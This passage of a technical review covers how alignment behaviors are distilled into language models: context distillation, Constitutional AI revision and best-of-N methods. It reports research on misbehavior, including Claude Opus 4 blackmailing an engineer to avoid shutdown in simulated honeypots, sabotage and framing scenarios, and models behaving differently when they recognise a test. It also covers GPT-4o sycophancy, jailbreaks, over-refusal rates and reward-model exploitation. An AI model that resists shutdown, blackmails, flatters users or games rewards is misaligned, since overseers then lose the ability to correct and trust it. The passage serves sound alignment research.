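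Newer methods teach models facts more effectively. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) found that training on the teacher's full distributions taught a model new information significantly better than standard SFT. Yan and colleagues store each document in its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. They measured word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on eight kinds of document that their method hadn't trained on. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 11.6 without the document, 42.5 with the document in its prompt and 30.1 after standard context distillation. When they also used reinforcement learning to train both the teacher and the student, the average reached 47.2. Some of this gain may come from learning to finish within the 1,024-token limit, since the training penalised unfinished answers.

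Even so, writing one document into an adapter took about 35 seconds on average, and more than ten minutes for very long conversations. The developer also has to repeat the process whenever a fact in the document changes. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) argues that training separately for each new context is too slow for interactive use, and proposes training one general mapping that handles new contexts directly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) also aims to absorb a new document almost instantly.

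Instructions that depend on the user are a different problem, which faster training can't solve. Suppose half of a service's users are nurses and half are children, and the system prompt tells the teacher which one is asking. When somebody asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller, the teacher gives a full dosing table 90% of the time to nurses and 10% of the time to children. The student sees only the question. The probability that minimises its average loss is the average of the teacher's two probabilities,

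$$q = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5,$$

so it gives the table to half the nurses and half the children. The loss can't fall below 0.368 nats however long training continues, because the information that separates the two cases is missing. The developer has to leave the line about the user in the student's prompt and remove only the rules that apply to everyone, as Snell and colleagues' two templates allow.

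### A readable instruction or trained behavior

Developers can read and debate a system prompt, and change it in minutes. OpenAI relied on this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, reported that the first fix was a new system message. An outsider had extracted both versions, so anyone could see that the old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. The edit evidently wasn't enough, since OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after releasing it, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

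OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of downloadable models that classify messages according to a policy the developer supplies with each request. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the policy stays out of the weights so that developers can revise it easily. This suits a moderation service whose rules differ between customers and change often.

An auditor can read the instruction and still not know what the model will do. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that models follow system prompts inconsistently, especially in long conversations, and that words like "fair" and "neutral" may mean different things to the developer and the user. Auditors therefore have to test what a prompt does as well as read it, just as they would have to test a trained model.

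Safety that depends only on a system prompt may also be shallow. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared models' internal activations with and without various prompts. Restrictive and permissive safety instructions produced almost identical patterns of change, with a correlation of 0.998 in commercial-scale models, and the paper offers this as an explanation for jailbreaks. But the measure records how much the activations change, and two instructions could change them equally while leading to opposite answers.

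Training a model to follow an instruction has practical advantages over leaving the instruction in its prompt. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can delete its system prompt, while removing trained behavior takes at least some work. Prompts also leak, as OpenAI's did, which is a problem if they contain anything confidential.

But nobody can find a sentence in the weights that causes a bad answer. The developer can keep $C$ as a readable statement of what the training was for, edit it and distill again, but the model may not behave as $C$ describes. Retraining can also leave the old behavior in place. Snell and colleagues taught a model to associate four tasks with index numbers, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When each number's training data contained only the inputs typical of its task, the model learned to recognise the task from the input and largely ignored the number.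 Given the wrong number, it still performed the input's usual task with 61% accuracy. This fell to 16% when each number was paired with inputs from all four tasks during training.

A developer who trains a behavior into a model can't fully rely on a prompt to correct it later, because the loss only constrains what the student does without $C$. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave distilled students the original context again. This did clear harm in 8 of 14 configurations, where students got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the context. An extra loss term that trains the student to give the same answer with or without the context reduced the harm in 12 of the 14. They did not test an edited version of the context. A student trained to be indifferent to an instruction might also respond less to a corrected one, which would make the prompt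 less useful for fixing mistakes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* that distilling safety rules teaches a model to associate sensitive topics with refusal. They instead put 107 rules in a separate document and train the model to consult it when a request seems risky. Qwen3-8B wrongly refused 5.1% of harmless but sensitive requests before any safety training, 18.9% after training on reasoning distilled from safety rules, and 4.3% after their full method, which also had the best safety score. But the full method includes reinforcement learning with a reward for answering harmless requests, and before that stage the model with the separate document still refused 15.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the reward, and relatively little from moving the rules out of the weights.

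### What later methods kept

Current versions still give extra text to the teacher but not the student, and often start both from the same model. They also still compare whole distributions, with the same kind of shortcut that Askell and colleagues used. Ye and colleagues, for example, compare only the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. The main change is that training is now often on-policy.

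*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a successor to Meta's templated preprompts. A language model writes a varied set of safety system prompts, and the researchers place each one in front of harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They then count how often each prompt turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. This tests the teacher directly, so before training, a developer can discard any instruction that barely changes the model's answers.

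## Training on answers the model has criticised and rewritten

Critique and revision improve an answer after the model has drafted it, whereas a system prompt influences the answer before it is written. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model at Anthropic on answers improved in this way. Their "constitution", a list of 16 short principles in plain English, replaced human labels of which answers were harmful.

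### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

The teacher was a 52-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained only to be helpful, so it readily complied with harmful requests. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify anything harmful in that answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next they asked it to remove the harmful content, and it rewrote the answer to advise against hacking. The researchers paired the new answer with the user's question and dropped everything in between.

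The rewritten exchange has the same format as the original, so the procedure can be repeated. Bai and colleagues ran it four times on each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. Each answer therefore required one draft, four critiques and four revisions, which would take a lot of compute to generate for every user. They ran the procedure on about 183,000 prompts, and a model wrote more than three quarters of these.

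The student was a pretrained model with no training as an assistant. According to the paper's introduction, it was trained on the final revisions, but according to the methods section, it was trained on the revisions from all four rounds. The researchers also trained it on the helpful model's answers to about 135,000 ordinary requests to keep it useful.

The researchers measured the effect of revision by scoring the answers with reward models trained on human judgements. With each revision, the harmlessness score rose, the helpfulness score fell, and the score from a model trained on both kinds of judgement rose. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. They warned that these reward models are less reliable at high scores, so the gains from later revisions may be smaller than they look.

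Bai and colleagues compared using critiques with simply telling the model to rewrite its answer. Critiques helped small models but made almost no difference for large ones, and many were inaccurate or exaggerated. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the fourth revision no longer says that theft is illegal. The researchers kept the critiques anyway, partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

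Crowdworkers compared the models in conversation and found the trained student less harmful than the helpful model, but also less helpful. It was more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues then trained the student further by reinforcement learning, with an AI model judging which of two answers was better, and this made it much more harmless. In 2022, training on revised answers was mainly a way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

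### Good answers that taught little

Anthropic returned to the method after a problem with its Claude 4 models. In 2025 it had tested models as agents in fictional companies, where they could act through tools such as email. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* stressed that these were controlled simulations and that there was no evidence of such behavior in real deployments. It also reported that the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test.

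In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to Claude 4's safety training, almost all of which was chat without tool use. Most of their experiments on rewritten answers used Claude Sonnet 4. It misbehaved at an average rate of 22% across three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to do wrong. These involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

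As a first remedy, the researchers had Claude generate scenarios similar to the honeypots, sampled answers from the model, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which it did not misbehave. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in a situation very like the test.

A short calculation helps to explain why. A filter removes bad answers and leaves the good ones as they were, so the teacher's distribution $T(p)$ is the model's own distribution $p$ restricted to good answers. Each good answer becomes more probable by the same factor, $1/P(\text{good})$, and the KL divergence is therefore

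$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(p)\,\|\,p\big) = -\ln P(\text{good}).$$

If the model behaves well on the training scenarios 78% of the time, as it did in the tests, the difference is $-\ln 0.78 \approx 0.25$ nats over a whole answer of perhaps several hundred tokens. The student can remove this difference by avoiding the bad action in these scenarios. The data doesn't train it to change its approach to them in any other way.

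Next, the researchers tried context distillation, sampling the answers with an added instruction. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly, and argue against rules the model found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. The researchers again kept only the transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

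Two sample transcripts show the difference. In both, the model declines a chance to cheat a rival AI system. Without the added instruction, it writes mostly about its goals and urgent work, and rules out sabotage in a couple of sentences. With the instruction, it lists its obligations, notes that altering the performance data would falsify records, and plans to object to the unfair comparison through proper channels. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap.

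### The "difficult advice" data

All of this training data still resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues wanted data that did not, so they moved the dilemma from the AI to the user. In the "difficult advice" data, someone could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks Claude what to do. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, by now a long document on how Anthropic wants the model to think and behave, into sections.
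2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a hard problem where a fair amount is at stake.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for instance by removing details that no real user would give.
5. Sample an answer under an added system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have a new instance of Claude review the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

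Sonnet 4 wrote the answers because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the behavior the researchers were trying to remove. The researchers also trained Sonnet 4 in the main experiments, so the gain didn't come from a stronger teacher.

In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, because setting one requires knowledge of the grid and should involve the people responsible for it. It then asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only responses whose effects are small and easy to reverse. The conversation involves no blackmail, threats to shut Claude down or tool use.

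| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers written under an added instruction | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | not reported | 2% |
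| Difficult advice without step 6 | not reported | 19% |

The difficult advice data, at 3 million tokens, worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times as large. Nearly all of its effect depended on the final rewrite. Training on the earlier answers, written under an added instruction, barely improved on the original 22%. An added instruction had worked well on the test-like scenarios, so it may be enough when the training situations resemble the test, while data from more distant situations needs better answers.

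Kutasov and colleagues removed the review and the rewrite together, while Bai and colleagues removed only the critique and kept the revision. The result may therefore not contradict Bai and colleagues' finding that critiques hardly helped large models. Telling the model to rewrite its answer in line with the constitution, without a review first, might have worked just as well.

### Showing an action and showing the reasons for it

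Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Suppose a model declines to falsify a safety record without giving a reason. That example fits a general commitment to honesty, but also a narrow rule about safety records or a habit of avoiding anything that might get the model caught. If the model adds that people rely on the record to catch mistakes, including its own, the example fits far fewer of these patterns, and the stated reason also applies to cases that don't involve records.

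In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by fine-tuning two copies of a small model on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

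They then wrote a specification explaining why a model should accept being shut down or replaced, trained two models on documents about it, and fine-tuned them on simple conversations. In tests like Anthropic's, misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included reasoning about the specification, reduced misbehavior to 48% and 14%, respectively. This baseline was modeled on the supervised part of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason over a written policy. When the researchers used much more fine-tuning data, the baseline no longer did worse on Qwen3-32B.

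Li and colleagues compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer ones of equal length, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misbehavior, so explanations are not the only addition that helps. Their clearest advantage was that models less often misused a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

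Reasons can also affect behavior more directly, because any considerations a model writes down before acting become part of the text that determines the action. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time after spelling out the ethical objections and 30% of the time otherwise. If training raises the share of answers that spell them out from 20% to 90%, misbehavior falls from 25% to 7.5%, even if the model responds to any given set of considerations as it did before.

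The transcripts are consistent with this. Before training, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical gray area and went ahead. After training on difficult advice, a model considered five options, including blackmail, and accepted the shutdown. In both the training data and these transcripts, "reasoning" means the explanation a user can read, since the researchers turned off the model's separate hidden reasoning in the training data.

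However, the experiments on Claude don't isolate the effect of reasons. The added instruction changed the tone and attitude of the answers as well as the explanations, and the final rewrite could have improved any aspect of the answers. A cleaner test would delete only the explanations and leave the rest of each answer unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why several of their methods work.

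### Whether the improvement carries over

Training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehavior on the tests but not in general. It brought no improvement on Anthropic's automated assessment, which checks for misbehavior in a wide range of situations. The difficult advice data gave the best overall result on an older version of that assessment. Production models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

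A developer who trains a model on something close to a test also can't rely on that test as a warning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0% on blackmail. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good character, because it and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on such scenarios. No other production model was, so the later models' scores are stronger evidence.

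Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the pipeline to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Their training data was also single-turn advice, and they tested the model on agent tasks and on long conversations with an adversary. Fine-tuning improved behavior mildly to significantly on all four safety tests, with little loss of capability. The team judged critique and rewriting the most important stage, and advised developers on a budget to use their best model for it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, wrote and rewrote the answers, so part of the gain may have come from that model's greater ability.

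The same team also trained on pairs in which the preferred answer was the rewritten one and the rejected answer came from a prompt that didn't include the desired trait. Ordinary DPO mostly lowered the probability of the rejected answers without raising that of the preferred ones. A modified version sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but it was harder to keep stable, and the team decided the gain didn't justify the extra difficulty.

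AI companies usually follow supervised training with reinforcement learning, which could undo the effects of the supervised training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by preparing four versions of a smaller Claude model and giving each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that began better behaved stayed ahead throughout. However, all three improved versions had also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of them on high-quality conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect of the difficult advice data would last without this other material. The reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness, which made it an easier test than training aimed at coding or mathematics would have been.

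OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* comes closer to that harder test, and its results are less encouraging. In March 2026 the company trained one model on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same amount about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The models still differed in the expected order on questions resembling the documents, but their average scores on agent tasks were about the same. OpenAI used fictional scenarios and no rewritten answers, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. But the finding makes it risky to assume that early gains will survive long training for capability.

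Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and Anthropic's own training system, and they can't say whether the methods will still work as models become more capable. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. They also note that a score of 0% covers only the scenarios they thought to test.

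### When the critic has the same blind spots

Critique and revision can correct only the faults that the critic detects. Suppose the model never detects the harm in 20 of every 100 harmful drafts, and each round of revision fixes 80% of the others that are still harmful. One round leaves 36 harmful answers and four rounds leave about 20. Further rounds remove almost none of these, and fine-tuning then trains the student to give them.

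Kutasov and colleagues had this problem when they filtered their test-like data with the preference model that Anthropic used as the reward model in Claude's training. This filter did even worse than the one that gave 15%. They think the preference model, like Claude, had a poor sense of appropriate behavior in such situations. Showing the critic the relevant part of the constitution gives it a standard from outside its own judgement, at least for problems the text covers.

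Small models can be poor critics of their own answers. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) removed the refusal behaviour from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, then had each model answer 90 harmful prompts, criticise its answers and rewrite them. The answers of the two Llama-based models became much less harmful, although Llama-3.1 tended to notice the harm and add a warning without removing the harmful content. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

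Removing refusals had damaged some of these models, which makes the failures harder to interpret. Qwen-2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 74% to 54%, close to chance, because it almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. It could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, so the problem may have been the kind of prompt more than a lack of knowledge.

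*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) also replicated Constitutional AI, applying the whole process to Llama 3-8B with DPO in place of reinforcement learning. The attack success rate fell by 40.8%, but helpfulness also fell by 9.8% and the final model showed clear signs of collapse. Zhang attributes the collapse to the poor quality of the answers a small model produces for its own training.

Some blindness comes from the position of the error in the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes, mostly in mathematics, either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. Tsui defined the blind spot as

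$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

and found an average of 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained for extended reasoning. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80% of a user's mistakes recovers from only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own text. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in Anthropic's experiments, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

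This supports using a new instance of the model for the final rewrite, as Kutasov and colleagues did, so that the answer no longer appears as the critic's own work. But that helps only with mistakes the model can recognise. When Tsui collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly points out that a model can't fill gaps in its knowledge by criticising itself.

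A separately trained critic can do better, according to the same survey, but its mistakes may still overlap with those of the model it criticises. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. To find out what a critic misses, a developer therefore needs people to read a sample of the answers the critic approved, because the answers it flagged reveal only the problems it can detect.

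## Training a model to imitate the best of many samples

In best-of-N sampling, a reward model picks the best of N answers, so the model that generated them doesn't need to find its own faults. Researchers can write down the exact distribution of the outputs, which they can't do for critique and revision. A developer therefore knows what the student is supposed to learn.

### The distribution the student should match

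Rank all the possible answers to a prompt by reward, with no two tied. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one ordinary sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns $y$ or something worse only when all N samples score no higher than $y$, which happens with probability $F(y)^N$. Subtracting the cases where every sample is worse than $y$ gives the formula proved by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*:

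$$p_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Suppose a model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from worst to best. The values of $F$ are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so best-of-four gives

$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13, \qquad 0.9^4 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.53, \qquad 1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34.$$

The probability of the worst answer falls from 60% to 13%, and the middle answer becomes the most likely. The best answer is selected whenever it is sampled, but most sets of four don't include it. With N = 16, the probabilities of the worst, middle and best answers become 0.0003, 0.19 and 0.81.

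Researchers usually describe best-of-N by two numbers, one of which is the win rate, or how often its answer beats one ordinary sample from the same model. If we draw the ordinary sample and N others, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins with probability $N/(N+1)$.

The other number is the KL divergence from the original model. When every individual answer is very rare, best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by about $N F(y)^{N-1}$. The average of $\ln F$ over the winning answers is $-1/N$, so the KL divergence is

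$$\ln N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| N | Win rate | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

The win rate is exact only if the samples are independent and never tie. In the three-answer example, best-of-four often returns the same answer as the ordinary sample, and counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 76%. The reward model that chose the answer also determines which answer wins, and people may disagree with its rankings.

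The KL formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. Papers had for years given it as an equality. In the three-answer example, the true divergence is 0.52 nats and the bound is 0.64. The bound is reasonably tight for long answers, where any exact wording is improbable.

Increasing N brings diminishing returns. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), reward grows at most as the square root of the KL divergence. Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the computation but raises that square root by only about a third. However, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that no other method achieves a meaningfully better win rate than best-of-N for the same divergence. This makes best-of-N outputs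 good training targets, since a model has to change relatively little to imitate them.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest way to distill best-of-N is to run it on a set of prompts and train the model with SFT on the highest-scoring response to each. Many researchers call this rejection sampling. Meta used it for Llama 2-Chat alongside the safety preprompts.

Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, used the method on a much larger scale at Meta. In each round they sampled 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, had a language model judge them, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the best answer to each prompt. After ten rounds the model averaged 8.22 on general chat benchmarks, against 8.25 for Meta's Llama 3 Instruct. They used only 9,000 human-labelled examples, while Llama 3 Instruct was trained with millions. The benchmarks didn't focus on safety.

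With 200 candidates, a judge that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 may award several answers a 9. To break such ties, Yasunaga and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, which produced values such as 9.21. This improved the judge by 17 points on RewardBench, a test of reward models. They also sampled from three versions of the model, because sampling only from the latest one could reinforce its hallucinations.

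SFT on winners minimises the forward KL, so with enough data and a flexible enough student it would reproduce best-of-N exactly, but in practice it can fall well short. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, tried it on a model that writes movie reviews and couldn't get high reward without moving far from the original model. One likely reason is that SFT discards most of the information from the reward model. The student is trained on only one of 16 scored answers, with no information about whether it won narrowly or what was wrong with the others.

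In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues made a theoretical comparison of SFT on good answers with best-of-N, using the task of generating strings of bits. When the model being trained could represent the right solution, SFT coped better as the strings grew longer. When it couldn't, which method did better depended on what exactly went wrong.

### BOND

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use the formula for best-of-N directly to estimate the probability that best-of-N would give to any answer. This lets them grade the student's answers as well as train the student on the teacher's. To estimate $F(y)$, they sample a few answers from the original model and count how many score no higher than $y$.

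Training on the student's own answers minimises the reverse KL. The researchers show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward $\ln F(y)$, the logarithm of the answer's percentile, and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty's weight is $1/(N-1)$, so it weakens as N grows. The logarithm makes the reward most sensitive to differences among bad answers, because rising from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds as much reward as rising from the 10th to the 100th.

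A student trained on forward KL can spread its probability too thinly, while one trained on reverse KL can collapse onto a few answers. BOND combines them in the Jeffreys divergence, where $q$ is the student:

$$J_\beta = (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_N\,\|\,q) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_N)$$

For an untrained student in the three-answer example, the forward KL to best-of-four is 0.52 and the reverse KL is 0.63. The Jeffreys divergence, which mixes the two, is 0.57 with $\beta = 0.5$. In a summarising test with N = 8, training on this mixture reduced both KL divergences. It raised the percentile of the student's answers about as much as reverse KL alone did, and more than forward KL alone.

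A large N is still a problem because drawing 64 answers for every training example is slow, and small errors in $F$ grow when it is raised to the 63rd power. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by distilling in small steps. Taking the best of two samples squares $F$, so taking the best of two from a model that already behaves like best-of-two gives $F^4$, which is best-of-four. In the example, $F$ falls from 0.6 to 0.36 and then to 0.13. Six perfect steps of best-of-two would give best-of-64.

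Each step samples from a reference model, called the anchor, which moves as the student improves. The practical version, J-BOND, shifts the anchor's weights about 2% of the way towards the student's at every training step. For each prompt, it draws two answers from the anchor and one from the student. It trains the student on the better anchor answer, and penalises the student's answer by $\ln 16$ if it scores below both. An answer of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\frac{1}{4}\ln 16 = \ln 2$, the same as under the $\ln F$ reward at $F = 0.5$.

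On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a better balance of reward and KL than ordinary reinforcement learning at any of the four penalty strengths tested. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma 1.1 beat Mistral 7B Instruct on safety and on following instructions, but the two models differ in far more than this training step.

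### Other ways to distill best-of-N

Amini and colleagues independently derived the same target. Their variational best-of-N uses only reverse KL, and they estimate $F$ once, before training starts. Raising N takes no extra computation because N is then just a number in the objective. For N = 10, a model trained with 32 samples per prompt, which took ten minutes to collect, did nearly as well as models trained with more.

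BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, trains on both the best and the worst of the N samples. It raises the probability of the best answer and, as DPO does, widens the gap between the two. In preference training, the developer usually has to guess how large this gap should be, but here the formula for best-of-N determines it. The average gap should be $(N-1)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)$, or 5.5 nats for N = 4.

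Amini and colleagues compared these methods on the movie-review model, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. They trained each method at several strengths and picked out the runs on the Pareto front, meaning that no other run had both a better score and a lower KL:

| Method | Share of the front (win rate) | Share of the front (average reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
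| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Gui and colleagues reported high win rates for BoNBoN with little effect on other aspects of the text, so its poor results here may partly reflect how a rival team set it up. In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, Amini and colleagues evaluated the models with a separate, larger reward model. Variational best-of-N clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning at low sampling temperatures and matched it at high ones. Running best-of-100 itself beat every trained model at every temperature, so distillation lost some of the gain.

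In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) showed that repeated best-of-N, with nothing keeping the model close to its starting point, converges on a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, according to the reward model. Their algorithm approaches almost the same policy with less compute, using two samples per prompt. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds and had GPT-4 score the model's conversations out of 10. The score rose from 7.99 after the first round to 8.20 after the third. With their variant of J-BOND, it fell from 7.86 to 7.78.

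More recently, Pukdee and colleagues studied preference pairs that set the best of N answers against a random one or the worst. A larger N makes the contrast in each pair clearer, but the pairs then give little information about how to rank two middling answers. They recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the main constraint. They analysed how well a reward model learns from such pairs, so it remains unclear how well a student trained on them with DPO would do.

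### Answers the model almost never gives

Best-of-N can raise an answer's probability at most N-fold, so it can't produce an answer the model would never give. Suppose a jailbreak gets a harmful answer 99% of the time. Best-of-16 has at least one safe answer among its samples with probability $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. The other 85% of the time it returns whichever harmful answer scored highest, and SFT would train the student on it. A developer can discard winners that score below some threshold, but then the student learns nothing about the prompts where it most needs training. An added instruction or a rewrite can work better here because it changes what the model produces.

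Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, in general, N must be very large when the original model gives good answers much less probability than the target policy does. Iterated methods such as BOND reach a large N with little compute, but they can't make a rare good answer more likely until it appears in a sample.

Developers often distill a large model into a small one and then align the small one, because that takes less computation. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) argue for aligning the large model first, because a distilled model keeps the common behaviors of the original but drops many of the rare ones, so later training may never sample the behavior the developer wants.

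Even if the behavior turns up, the usual KL penalty makes it harder to reinforce. Suppose training should raise the probability of a good answer to 10%. If the reference model gives that answer a probability of 1%, the penalty on it is $\beta \ln 10 \approx 2.3\beta$. If compression has reduced that probability to one in a million, the penalty is $11.5\beta$, which may outweigh the reward.

Cha and Cho say that DPO has a similar problem, because its updates vanish when the reference gives the preferred answer very little probability. This isn't quite right, because the updates are at full strength at the start of training, when the student and the reference are identical. But they can fade before the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one.

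In the first experiment, each "model" was a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The full model covered six clusters of points, the compressed one covered three or four, and the reward favoured a single cluster. Over 20 runs, aligning before compressing gave higher reward and more consistent results with both reinforcement learning and DPO. The second experiment used small language models, with 360 million parameters before compression and 135 million after. Aligning first did better on every measure with reinforcement learning. With DPO it gave higher reward, but the model compressed first covered slightly more of the original distribution.

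The language-model test is weak evidence about rare behavior. Its reward favored text to which another small model assigned high probability, and that model had been trained on the 360-million-parameter model's more predictable output. Aligning first also meant aligning a model nearly three times as large, so size could explain part of the advantage. Compressing a model after alignment still drops rare behaviors. In a safety-trained model, these might include refusals of unusual requests, which the experiments didn't cover.

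### When the reward model is wrong

The arithmetic that finds a rare good answer finds a rare mistake just as well. Suppose 1% of a model's answers have a flaw that makes them useless, such as a confidently invented source, and the reward model scores these above everything else. It ranks all other answers correctly. If we measure quality as a percentile among the sound answers and count flawed answers as zero, best-of-N gives:

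| N | Average percentile according to the reward model | Flawed answers | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 4% | 77% |
| 16 | 94% | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 98% | 47% | 52% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 92% | 8% |

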